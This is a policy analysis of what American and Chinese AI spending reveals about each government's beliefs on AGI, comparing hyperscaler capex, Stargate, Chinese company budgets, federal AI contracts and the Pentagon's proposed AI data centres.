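# Company AI investment and state budgets as evidence of what the United States and China believe about AGI

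## What is being inferred, and why from spending?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Several American companies say they are trying to build it. This takes enormous amounts of frontier compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run the most capable models. In the United States, companies pay for most of this. The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet that run very large data centres and rent out computing. Meta and ventures such as Stargate (the data-centre programme of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle) also pay for compute. In China, companies share the cost with state funds, state banks and state-owned firms, and total spending is far smaller.

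Commentators often treat these sums as a guide to what the two countries think. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls the American and Chinese patterns of investment "different theories of how AI competition is won", the American one based on frontier capability and the Chinese one on adoption at scale. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws a similar contrast. Both quickly infer what a country believes from where the money goes. The JPMorganChase study lists Stargate, a private venture, alongside permitting reform and executive action as ways in which the United States promotes frontier development. CSIS attributes an expectation of imminent productivity gains to "American stakeholders", a phrase that covers both a cabinet secretary and a fund manager. Inferring government belief from company spending may be sound, but it needs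 an argument, because governments and companies spend for different reasons.

Analysts look at spending because the direct evidence is poor. Governments rarely publish an estimate of when AGI will arrive, and JPMorganChase notes that neither Washington nor Beijing has much incentive to disclose its progress or its constraints. Officials can also mislead on purpose. A ministry that wants a bigger budget has reason to sound certain about AGI, and a government that wants to avoid alarming a rival has reason to sound uninterested. In 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, staged a debate between an imaginary believer and an imaginary sceptic on whether China was racing to AGI. The sceptic took Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang at his word when he said that China would not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition. The believer called this diplomatic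 rhetoric, meant to keep American policymakers calm. His statement fits both readings. Spending at least costs the spender money, and listed companies and legislatures publish accounts.

### Probability, date and stakes

A government's AGI belief is its working estimate of whether AGI will come, how soon, and how much it would matter. Talk of "believing in AGI" tends to combine these questions. ChinaTalk defines "AGI-pilled" as the belief that AI able to surpass people in essentially all relevant cognitive domains is possible and likely to emerge within years rather than decades. This definition covers probability and timing, but the newsletter adds that the belief justifies large-scale investment, which follows only if the stakes are also high. JPMorganChase attributes a different view to the Biden administration, that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China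 achieved it first, with no estimate of when it would arrive.

A small calculation shows why the parts need separating. Three imaginary governments all put the chance that AGI ever arrives at 60%, and each is deciding whether to build a $100 billion cluster of chips that stays useful for five years. For simplicity, the cluster has no other use, and owning it when AGI arrives secures the whole benefit of being first. Building makes sense if *p* × *V* > *C*, where *p* is the chance that AGI arrives within those five years, *V* is the value of being first and *C* is the cost.

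| Government | *p* (AGI within five years) | *V* (value of being first) | *p* × *V* | Builds the $100 billion cluster? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | $1,000 billion | $300 billion | Yes |
| B | 30% | $200 billion | $60 billion | No |
| C | 5% | $1,000 billion | $50 billion | No |

A disagrees with B only about the stakes and with C only about the date. Neither B nor C has a cluster, so an observer could easily mistake both for governments that think AGI will never come. C may even be spending heavily on universities and chip factories, which are a better investment for a government that expects AGI in 2050 than processors that will be obsolete in a few years.

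All three estimates depend on the definition of AGI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, describes "powerful AI" that outperforms humans across most or all cognitive tasks. An official who expects AGI soon in a looser sense may think that version is distant. A government may also have no settled estimate. JPMorganChase describes American policy since the Biden years as "all-weather", built to cope with several scenarios for how AI develops. Spending under such a policy would reflect a range of possibilities, so it would be a mistake to infer a single forecast from it.

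### Whose belief

"The government" is shorthand for a leader, ministries, a legislature and intelligence services, which can disagree. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, argued that much of what looks like a state's choice results from bargaining among officials who speak for their own departments. Critics replied that he had exaggerated the power of departments. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how American and British officials judged the intentions of the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany, found some support for the critics. Cyrus Vance, Jimmy Carter's secretary of state, and Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, kept defending their assessments of the Soviet Union long after they left office, so they seem to have believed them and not just voiced their departments' interests. An observer therefore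 cannot deduce what an official believes about AGI from the office he or she holds.

Whose beliefs are worth estimating therefore depends on the decision. The views of the president and a few advisers matter most for whether the United States will tighten controls on chip exports or open talks with Beijing. A large public computing programme would also need Congress to believe in it, because Congress appropriates the money. Intelligence agencies control little of the AI budget, but they write the estimates that others read. In China the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior policymaking body, sets the direction, while ministries and local governments choose most of the projects. CSIS reports that 80 percent of the competition among Chinese firms for government support takes place at the local level. A list of subsidised data centres may be better evidence of a provincial official's idea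 of a growth industry than of Xi Jinping's view of AGI. ChinaTalk makes the same criticism of its own question, whether China is racing, which it says "assumes a monolith where none exists".

A state's aims change as the people in charge change, but models of signalling usually give each state a fixed hidden character. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Data centres outlast administrations, so this year's construction may reflect the beliefs of someone who has already left office.

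### Reading belief from action

Economists' standard way of inferring preferences from behaviour is the theory of revealed preference, which began with a 1938 proposal by Paul Samuelson. He proposed that a shopper who takes one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. The condition that she could have afforded the other matters here because American export controls limit which chips Chinese buyers can get, and not buying an unavailable chip reveals no preference. Choices also reflect both beliefs and tastes. A man who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely, or he may just hate getting wet. Governments B and C pose the same problem.

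In international relations, Jack Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000), a profile of the Columbia political scientist, credits Jervis with the distinction between signals and indices. Signals are statements of intent that an actor can make easily, whether or not they are true. Indices are behaviour too burdensome, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake. A speech about AI is therefore a signal, while a large sum already spent looks more like an index.

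Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways a leader can send a costly signal. He can tie his hands by creating a later penalty for not following through, such as the anger of voters who heard his promise. Or he can sink costs by paying now for something like a mobilisation of troops, which is meant to work as a signal because a state with little at stake would not bother to pay. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation does both, since the state pays whatever happens and also becomes more likely to win a war. In his model states can bluff, which they cannot do when a signal only ties hands or only sinks costs. His point also applies to data centres, which cost money but are useful to their owner.

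CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in a 2023 brief and added two further kinds of cost: installment costs, which the sender pays over time in the future, and reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but can recover later. A data centre that earns rent is a reducible cost, so it is weaker evidence of conviction than a monument of the same price. CSET also warns that companies may have interests at odds with their home country's and that not all signals are intentional. Both warnings apply to frontier compute. When Microsoft buys chips, Microsoft bears the cost, so the sunk-cost argument applies to Microsoft. Extending it to the White House requires a further premise, for example that the White House ordered the purchase, paid for it or could have stopped it.

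Another gap is that Fearon's argument concerns what a state wants and how far it will go to get it, while a belief about AGI is mainly an estimate of what a technology will do and when. A state can badly want to lead in AI and still have no idea when AGI will come.

Governments do not judge one another's intentions in the way these models suggest. Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, along with interviews with former officials, to study three episodes: British views of Germany before the Second World War, and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. Political leaders relied on their existing beliefs and their personal impressions of the other side's leaders. Neville Chamberlain took Hitler's private assurances as evidence, and Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change his mind. Intelligence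 services preferred to count weapons. She also found circular reasoning in American estimates, where analysts assumed something about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those forces. Estimates of Chinese computing are open to the same error when analysts fill gaps left by secrecy with guesses about what Beijing wants. Her evidence covers Western democracies judging authoritarian rivals, and she did not ask whether the judgements were correct, so it shows which evidence officials use but not which evidence they should use.

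### The spending terms

"Spending" can refer to several different quantities. Capital spending, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lasting assets such as buildings, servers and chips. It includes assets unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

The main distinction in American government spending is between an obligation, which is money that an agency has legally committed, and an outlay, which is money that the government has paid out. Headlines often use a third figure, a contract's potential value or ceiling, which is the most that an agency may spend under it. Patell and Guest cite awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI "with a ceiling of US$200 million" as a sign of the government's interest in military AI. If an agency signs a contract with a $200 million ceiling, orders $10 million of work and pays $2 million by the end of the year, the obligation is $10 million and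 the outlay is $2 million. Only the obligation and the outlay reduce what the agency can spend elsewhere. In Jervis's terms, a ceiling is closer to a signal and an outlay to an index.

State money is the widest term, covering budget outlays, state funds, investment by state-owned companies, and government tax relief and guarantees. It matters most for China, where much public support never appears as a budget line. In January 2025, for instance, the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years, through equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing. The bank expects to get much of that back, so comparing the full amount with an American outlay would overstate China's support. Adding state money to company capex can also count the same yuan twice, once when a state fund buys shares in a company and again when the company spends the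 proceeds on servers.

### What a misreading costs

Beijing might overestimate Washington's belief in AGI by mistaking the hyperscalers' construction for a government plan to reach AGI first and use it. Some writers think that sole possession of very powerful AI would give a state a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning lasting dominance across every lever of power. That may be technically impossible, but Patell and Guest describe how a rival that believed in it and feared for its survival might still consider preventive war or take reckless risks in its own AI development to keep up. The experts they cite disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. There is already a precedent for confusing a company with the state. Patell and Guest quote research on Chinese military writers, who treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by Alphabet's subsidiary DeepMind, as an extension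 of American state power.

American officials can make the same mistake about China. Snyder summarises Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer leave others less safe and provoke them to do the same. He also reports that leaders tend to make this worse by overestimating how far an opponent intends the harm it does and underestimating how far the opponent is reacting to them. An American official who reads Alibaba's data centres as a state drive for AGI may respond with tighter controls and faster development, and Chinese officials may then conclude that a race is on.

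Underestimating is also risky. If Washington wrongly decides that Beijing does not take AGI seriously, it will see no reason to reassure Chinese leaders about how America would use a lead, or to propose limits that they might have accepted. It may also plan on having more time than it has. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated, from the rate at which the German army was expanding, that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939.

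## How much do American and Chinese companies invest in AI compute?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spend more on AI data centres than any other companies, as Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) noted in April. Between July and September 2026 they spent about $210 billion on capital assets, nearly twice as much as in the same months of 2025. The largest comparable Chinese figure is ByteDance's, up to $70 billion for the whole of 2026, which the company was still discussing when the figure became public in May. Inferring beliefs from these figures requires knowing what spending they include and who supplies the money.

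### The American record since 2024

The four companies' spending rose by about 64% in 2025 and will rise by almost 80% in 2026 if their forecasts hold. In *Follow the CAPEX*, an analyst's quarterly tally, Fitzgerald (2026) put their third-quarter spending at over $210 billion, or 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. They spent $410 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). Their forecasts for 2026 add up to $720–740 billion.

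Published totals for the same quarter differ by a few billion dollars. The Financial Times counted $207 billion for the third quarter, including $75.8 billion for Amazon, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of its report. Fitzgerald puts Amazon at $78.7 billion because he adds finance leases, contracts under which a company rents equipment for most of its working life and accounts for it much like a purchase. That difference explains almost all of the gap between $207 billion and $210 billion.

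Amazon has the largest budget of the four. It spent $128 billion in 2025, and in February it planned $200 billion for 2026, which it raised to $220 billion in July (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its third-quarter spending was more than double the $34.2 billion that CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025) gave for the same quarter a year earlier. Fitzgerald's total for the four companies is just over $515 billion for the year so far, and subtracting the other three leaves about $179 billion for Amazon. To finish the year at $220 billion, Amazon would have to cut spending to between $40 billion and $50 billion in the fourth quarter. Either the third quarter was unusually heavy or Amazon will overshoot. Multiplying one quarter's spending by four, which gives $840 billion for the group, is a bad way to estimate annual spending.

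Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, up from about $24 billion a year before. Its forecast for 2026 has risen from $175–185 billion in January to $195–205 billion now. It had spent about $132 billion by the end of September, so reaching the forecast would take another $63–73 billion in the last three months, more than in any quarter so far. Mint attributes a $5 billion rise in the forecast in April to the purchase of Intersect, a company that supplies energy to data centres, so that part of the increase had little to do with extra chips.

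Microsoft's figures are the easiest to misread, because its financial year runs from July to June. According to its *FY27 Q1* release, the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026 was the first of its fiscal 2027. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in that quarter. This brought its spending since January to $118.1 billion, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, forecast spending of about $170 billion for the calendar year. She also expected more than $50 billion in the quarter from October to December, and $118.1 billion plus a little over $50 billion comes to about $170 billion.

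Older reports mix calendar and fiscal years. In autumn 2025 the four companies' forecasts for "this year" came to more than $380 billion, but Microsoft's part covered the twelve months to June 2026. Investor.bg's *Кои са печелившите и губещите от бума на разходите за AI*, a Bulgarian summary of CNBC's reporting, pointed this out. It also gave Microsoft's capital spending for the year to June 2025 as $64.55 billion and noted that the number was much higher with leases. That figure is not comparable with this year's $170 billion, because the periods are eighteen months apart and only the later figure includes finance leases. Comparing them would wrongly suggest that Microsoft's spending had grown by more than 160%.

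Accounting may also explain a drop in Microsoft's forecast this summer. In April the four companies' plans came to as much as $725 billion. Subtracting Amazon's $200 billion and the upper ends of Alphabet's and Meta's ranges ($190 billion and $145 billion) leaves about $190 billion for Microsoft. Its July forecast was $175 billion, yet NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* reported that Microsoft had affirmed its plans, apart from the effect of an accounting change. If those sums are right, the forecast fell by about $15 billion without any change in what the company meant to build. Microsoft cut the forecast again in October, to $170 billion, because data-centre capacity it expected from outside suppliers arrived late. Its head of investor relations said that its underlying plans were the same.

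Meta spent $34.9 billion in the quarter and expects to spend $135–145 billion for the year, according to Meta (2026). Its January forecast was $115–135 billion. Unlike the other three, it had no established cloud business, so it cannot justify the spending by citing cloud customers who pay for the data centers.

Nobody has published a firm total for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely unless the industry agrees to slow down. Bank of America's estimate for the hyperscalers goes up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). SpaceX, which now also builds the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, plans to invest $88.1 billion this year and $278 billion in Colossus in 2027, according to the Financial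 Times. The 2027 figure would exceed what the four larger companies together spent in 2024. But SpaceX listed its shares only in June, and its plan deserves less weight than the forecast of a firm that has met its targets for years.

The forecasts have mostly proved too low. During 2025 Alphabet raised its range from $75–85 billion to $91–93 billion, and Amazon raised its forecast from $118 billion to $125 billion and then spent $128 billion. For 2026 the combined forecast rose from just over $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, then fell slightly in October, its first decrease. Morgan Stanley's older estimate of $2.9 trillion for data-centre equipment across the industry between 2025 and 2028 already looks low. The four companies' spending in 2025 and 2026 plus a trillion dollars in 2027 would account for more than $2.1 trillion of it, although their totals include some spending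 unrelated to data centres. NDTV Profit reports that data-centre companies have also indicated that they could slow down if they had to.

### What the figures count

Amazon's $220 billion covers warehouse robots, semiconductors and satellites as well as data centres. Of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion (about 65%) went to its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS rents out ordinary storage and computing as well as AI chips, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, argues that AI customers also buy more of the ordinary services, which makes the two hard to separate. Alphabet says the vast majority of its spending goes to technical infrastructure that supports AI.

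The assets also differ in how long they last. Alphabet reported that about 65% of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and 35% on data centres, whose useful lives range from seven to forty years. *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a report on Microsoft's results by the Chinese newswire 财联社, says that short-lived assets, chiefly processors, made up about 75% of the company's capital spending in the latest quarter, up from about 66% in the three quarters before. Companies will therefore need to repeat a large part of today's spending within a few years just to maintain capacity.

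Rising prices also make spending a less accurate measure of computing capacity. Mint reported in the spring that memory-chip prices had soared and that hyperscalers were having to wait or pay more for everything from fibre-optic cable to land. Meta attributed part of its April increase to higher component prices. If a company's budget rises by a fifth while its suppliers' prices also rise, the amount of computing it can buy grows by less than a fifth. A foreign analyst who converted the dollars into chips at last year's prices would overestimate American capacity.

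Some commitments do not appear in capital spending and resemble a government's obligations more than its outlays. At the end of September Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and had another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. These commitments extend past 2031, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. They cover energy and inventory as well as capacity, and some of the inventory consists of Google's own AI chips, which it now sells to other companies. In July Meta disclosed commitments of almost $700 billion.

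Meta also uses partnerships that keep buildings off its books. It owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will rent the finished sites starting in 2028 and 2029. Its share of the cost is about $8 billion, and its partners will pay about $33 billion. Fitzgerald says he does not know whether Meta's reported capital spending will include even its own share.

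Ordinary renting shifts capital spending from one company's accounts to another's. When Meta rents servers from AWS, Amazon records the purchase of the servers as capital spending and Meta records only the rent. Amazon (2026) listed new AWS agreements with Meta and OpenAI in its third-quarter release, and Alphabet told investors that its use of other firms' cloud capacity would reduce its margins. OpenAI, like other AI laboratories, uses a great deal of computing that appears in larger companies' budgets. The four companies' total is therefore better evidence of how much compute exists than of which company wants it.

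### Where the money comes from

For most of their history these companies paid for buildings out of the cash their businesses produced. Free cash flow is the cash a company takes in from operations minus what it spends on property and equipment. In the third quarter, Meta took in $32.79 billion from operations and had capital spending of $34.91 billion, so its free cash flow was minus $2.12 billion. This was its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it listed on the stock market in 2012.

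Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.07 billion in the latest quarter. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports minus $5.9 billion for the previous quarter, the first negative figure in the company's 22 years on the stock market. Not all of the latest shortfall came from AI, because Alphabet also paid $5.2 billion that quarter for a 2018 European Commission fine. Without that payment, the shortfall would have been about $3.9 billion.

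Amazon has gone further into the red. Its free cash flow was $38.2 billion in 2024 and $11.2 billion in 2025, but in the twelve months to September 2026 it had an outflow of $42.4 billion, mostly in the third quarter. The Financial Times put the outflow for that quarter alone at $33.5 billion, though news reports sometimes present the $42.4 billion as a quarterly loss. Microsoft was the exception, with free cash flow of $18.6 billion, about $10 billion more than analysts expected, partly because late deliveries held down its spending. The four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year.

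Reported profit is a poor guide to what a company can afford. Amazon's net income was $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but this included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, primarily from its investments in Anthropic (Amazon 2026). Those gains did not pay for servers, and Amazon's free cash flow for the year to June was minus $7.6 billion.

The companies have borrowed money and sold shares to cover the difference. In the third quarter, Alphabet raised $28.7 billion by selling notes, a form of bond, and $12.4 billion by selling new shares gradually at market prices, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). It still had $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September, so it was borrowing by choice. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together issued $218 billion of investment-grade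 bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24, and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027. If Bank of America's highest estimate for 2027 is right, the hyperscalers will spend about $163 billion more than they take in.

Chip suppliers have begun to finance their customers. Meta has announced plans to issue $95 billion of securities with the backing of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which make the chips it buys. Such deals make the chipmakers' finances depend more on their customers' building plans, and make chip orders weaker evidence of outside demand.

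Shareholders have reacted unevenly. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results, cutting its market value by about $500 billion, while Microsoft's rose in late trading after it reported lower spending and stronger cash flow. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta can keep building despite such falls, but they need investors' patience more than they did in 2024, when they could pay with their own money. None of the money in these accounts is a federal appropriation, though Amazon's figures are net of "incentives", which can include government help.

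### Stargate

Stargate is a private pledge, although it looks more like a government programme than the other investments do. President Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025 with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle. The partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. Trump's contribution was to promise help with obstacles such as electricity supply.

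OpenAI's announcement of Stargate named SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX as the first equity funders. SoftBank took responsibility for finance and OpenAI for operations. MGX is an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, with the sovereign investor Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Stargate therefore has state money behind it, from Abu Dhabi rather than the US government.

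Equity covers only part of the cost. In May 2025, the developer Crusoe and its partners said they had secured $15 billion in debt and equity for eight buildings with 1.2 gigawatts of power at Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas. That sum excludes the chips. Oracle supplies the chips and rents the capacity to OpenAI, so adding Stargate's $500 billion to Oracle's capital budget would count many of the same servers twice. Oracle said in October that its capital spending would peak this fiscal year and next, and that it would raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030.

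Far less than $500 billion has gone into finished buildings. OpenAI was running its first workloads at Abilene by September 2025, when the partners named five more American sites, bringing the programme to nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of planned investment over three years. Most of the sites had yet to open. The full pledge was $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, or about $50 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the whole Abilene campus would cost about $60 billion, 12% of the pledge. This is a rough estimate, because costs per gigawatt vary with the chips and the partners publish planned gigawatts rather than how much they have spent.

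OpenAI's other announcements are larger still, totaling about $1 trillion in infrastructure deals by autumn 2025 with partners including Nvidia, Oracle and Broadcom, according to Investor.bg. Like a contract ceiling, this total is what OpenAI may spend over many years if it can pay.

### Chinese companies

Less is known about Chinese spending, partly because the biggest spender, ByteDance, the Beijing company that developed TikTok, is private and does not publish accounts. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026), citing people familiar with the discussions, reported that the company was considering spending up to $70 billion this year, more than double its 2025 spending, which was therefore below $35 billion. ByteDance expected to pay for much of the increase from its 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion, but a $70 billion budget would exceed that profit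 by about $20 billion. The $70 billion figure is an upper limit from unnamed sources, so it should carry less weight than Meta's published range, which is twice as high.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, made the clearest public pledge. In February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous decade. In November 2025 it reported spending about 120 billion yuan over the previous four quarters. At that rate it would spend 360 billion yuan in three years, so a small increase would take it past the pledge. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts that 380 billion might be too little. The pledge averages about $18 billion a year, and Amazon spent more than four times that in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

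Alibaba's cash flow was negative in 2025, with a net outflow of 21.8 billion yuan in the quarter to September. The company attributed this to its investment in cloud infrastructure and heavy spending to compete for one-hour delivery customers. That September it also borrowed about $3.2 billion by selling convertible bonds, and it set aside about 80% of the proceeds for data centres and cloud services.

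Cash payments and accounting capex need separate columns because they can differ widely, as they did at Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. Accounting capex records equipment when the company takes it on, whereas the cash figure records what the company pays suppliers during the period, which may be for machines that arrived earlier or have yet to arrive. In the third quarter of 2025, Tencent reported capital expenditure of 13.0 billion yuan, down 24% from a year earlier, but paid out 20.0 billion yuan for capital expenditure. An analyst who looked only at the first figure would have reported that Tencent was pulling back and missed that its cash payments were about 50% higher than that figure.

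Companies may pay for equipment before or after it arrives. Microsoft's cash payments for property and equipment grew faster than its total capital spending in the latest quarter. The company attributed this to the delay between receiving goods and paying for them, and to a smaller share of finance leases. Tencent reportedly had its first negative free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026. This may reflect payments for equipment that arrives later, so it is weak evidence of how much computing capacity Tencent had in place by June.

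Baidu, the search company, spends less. It said in November 2025 that it had invested well over 100 billion yuan in AI since it launched its Ernie chatbot in March 2023. That total covers AI investment in general over more than two and a half years, so it is not comparable with one year's capital spending. China's state telecom operators also build AI data centres, but their spending counts as state spending.

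The table gives the latest figures. The Chinese rows are plans, and the Alibaba row covers three years.

| Company | Capital spending, July–September 2026 | Planned capital spending | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $78.7 billion ($75.8 billion without finance leases) | about $220 billion in 2026 | –$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion in 2026 | –$9.1 billion |
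| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion in calendar 2026 | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion in 2026 | –$2.1 billion |
| **Four American companies** | **about $210 billion** | **$720–740 billion in 2026** | **about –$26 billion** |
| ByteDance | no public accounts | up to $70 billion in 2026, under discussion | no public accounts |
| Alibaba | – | at least $53 billion over three years from 2025 | – |

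ByteDance's upper figure, a third of Alibaba's pledge and the $11 billion or so that Tencent spent in 2024 add up to a rough Chinese total of almost $100 billion for one year. That is about a seventh of what the four American companies plan to spend. Most of the Chinese total comes from a ByteDance budget that the company may not have adopted. The dollar ratio is also a poor guide to the ratio in computing power, because construction costs differ and export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy.

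### Who holds the machines

Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim measured computing power directly in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers that came into use since 2019, estimated each one's performance from its chips, and added up the results by owner and country. Companies held about 40% of the total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. Governments and universities, which had run most of the large machines a few years earlier, held less than a fifth in 2025.

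The United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China about 15%. These shares are based on where the machines are located, so a cluster that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia does not count as Chinese. Pilz and his colleagues estimated that their data covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and machines that their owners keep secret are likely to be missing. If Chinese owners are more secretive than American ones, 15% is too low. The figure for companies may also be wrong, because classified government machines would not appear in public sources.

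The shares are also old for this industry. Fitzgerald puts the four American companies' capital spending over their whole history at just over $2 trillion. They have spent about $925 billion of that since January 2025, so nearly half came during or after the year the study appeared. Chinese companies spend perhaps a seventh as much, so the American share has probably not shrunk since then, although Chinese firms' use of rented computers abroad could be growing without showing up in either country's total.

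## How much do the two governments spend?

US government agencies commit far less money to AI than American companies do. Over two and a half years they obligated $7.2 billion under AI contracts, about as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together now spend on capital assets in three days. The Trump administration has asked Congress for far more, but Congress had approved almost none of it by mid-November 2026. The Chinese state probably spends several times as much as Washington. Its money passes through budgets, investment funds, banks and state-owned companies, and nobody publishes a total that avoids double counting.

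### Federal AI contracts

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has published a count of federal AI contracts every two years since 2022. The latest, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), found 1,743 new contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions included "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, which had a potential value of $91.8 billion. Defense Department contracts accounted for $90.7 billion, or about 99%, of that potential value.

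The two totals differ so much mainly because most of the potential value is in order-dependent contracts, in which an agency agrees on general terms and a spending ceiling with a supplier and then prices each order separately. For example, the US Army's August 2025 agreement with Palantir, a data-analysis company, lets the Army buy up to $10 billion of software and services over ten years. A high ceiling costs an agency nothing and saves it from running a new competition if demand grows.

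Timing widens the gap further. Agencies can obligate only money that Congress has already appropriated, so obligations build up gradually even on a contract that an agency means to use in full. Many of the contracts in the count are also new. The $91.8 billion is therefore a poor forecast of spending, and so is the 99% defence share, which is calculated from contract ceilings. By number of contracts, the Defense Department's share is about three-quarters.

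Denford and colleagues report that obligations grew by 966% from their previous count of $675 million. But the previous count covered about 20 months and the new one covers about 30, so obligations per month rose about sevenfold, from roughly $34 million to $240 million, or around $2.9 billion a year. That is still very fast growth, though from a low base. Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The 2024 dataset had 489 contracts in all, but the agency breakdown lists 657 for the Defense Department that year, perhaps because the breakdown includes contracts from earlier years.

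A search for "AI" in contract descriptions counts consultancy contracts that mention AI but have little to do with frontier compute, and misses general cloud contracts that agencies use to run large models. Classified contracts do not appear in public records. Two industry codes, one for professional and technical services and one for information businesses, account for 98% of the spending, although many contracts have no code yet. Agencies seem to have been buying mostly expertise, research and software. Denford and colleagues could not work out how much of the money was going to data centres.

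### The Pentagon's request for its own AI data centres

In its federal budget request for fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027), the administration proposed a large set of AI data centres that the military would own. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes the $29.5 billion plan, called the AI Arsenal initiative. The Pentagon would build secure data centres at several sites and fill them with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. It says that until now it has paid for scattered clusters of GPUs.

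The Pentagon's procurement budget has a $4.2 billion line for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* and MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones*. Defence Blog found that the line had received nothing in fiscal 2025 or 2026. The largest figure, from MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, is $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. The smaller sums are probably parts of the $46 billion, with the rest in other accounts such as research or construction, so adding all three would count some money two or three times. The full $46 billion is only about what Microsoft spent on capital assets between July and September.

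None of this money is in the Pentagon's ordinary budget, which Congress normally decides each year as discretionary appropriations. The *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defense Department, splits the request into $1,100 billion of discretionary money and $350 billion of mandatory money. The AI data centres depend on the mandatory money, which Congress would have to approve through reconciliation. This procedure lets the Senate pass certain spending and tax changes by a simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate.

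Republican appropriators disliked this arrangement from the start. The House Appropriations Committee called it "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* sets out the practical objections. The stopgap laws that keep agencies running when Congress misses its deadline do not extend reconciliation money. Agencies have also been slow to use this money, and had obligated only half of the 2025 reconciliation law's defence funds almost a year after Congress passed it.

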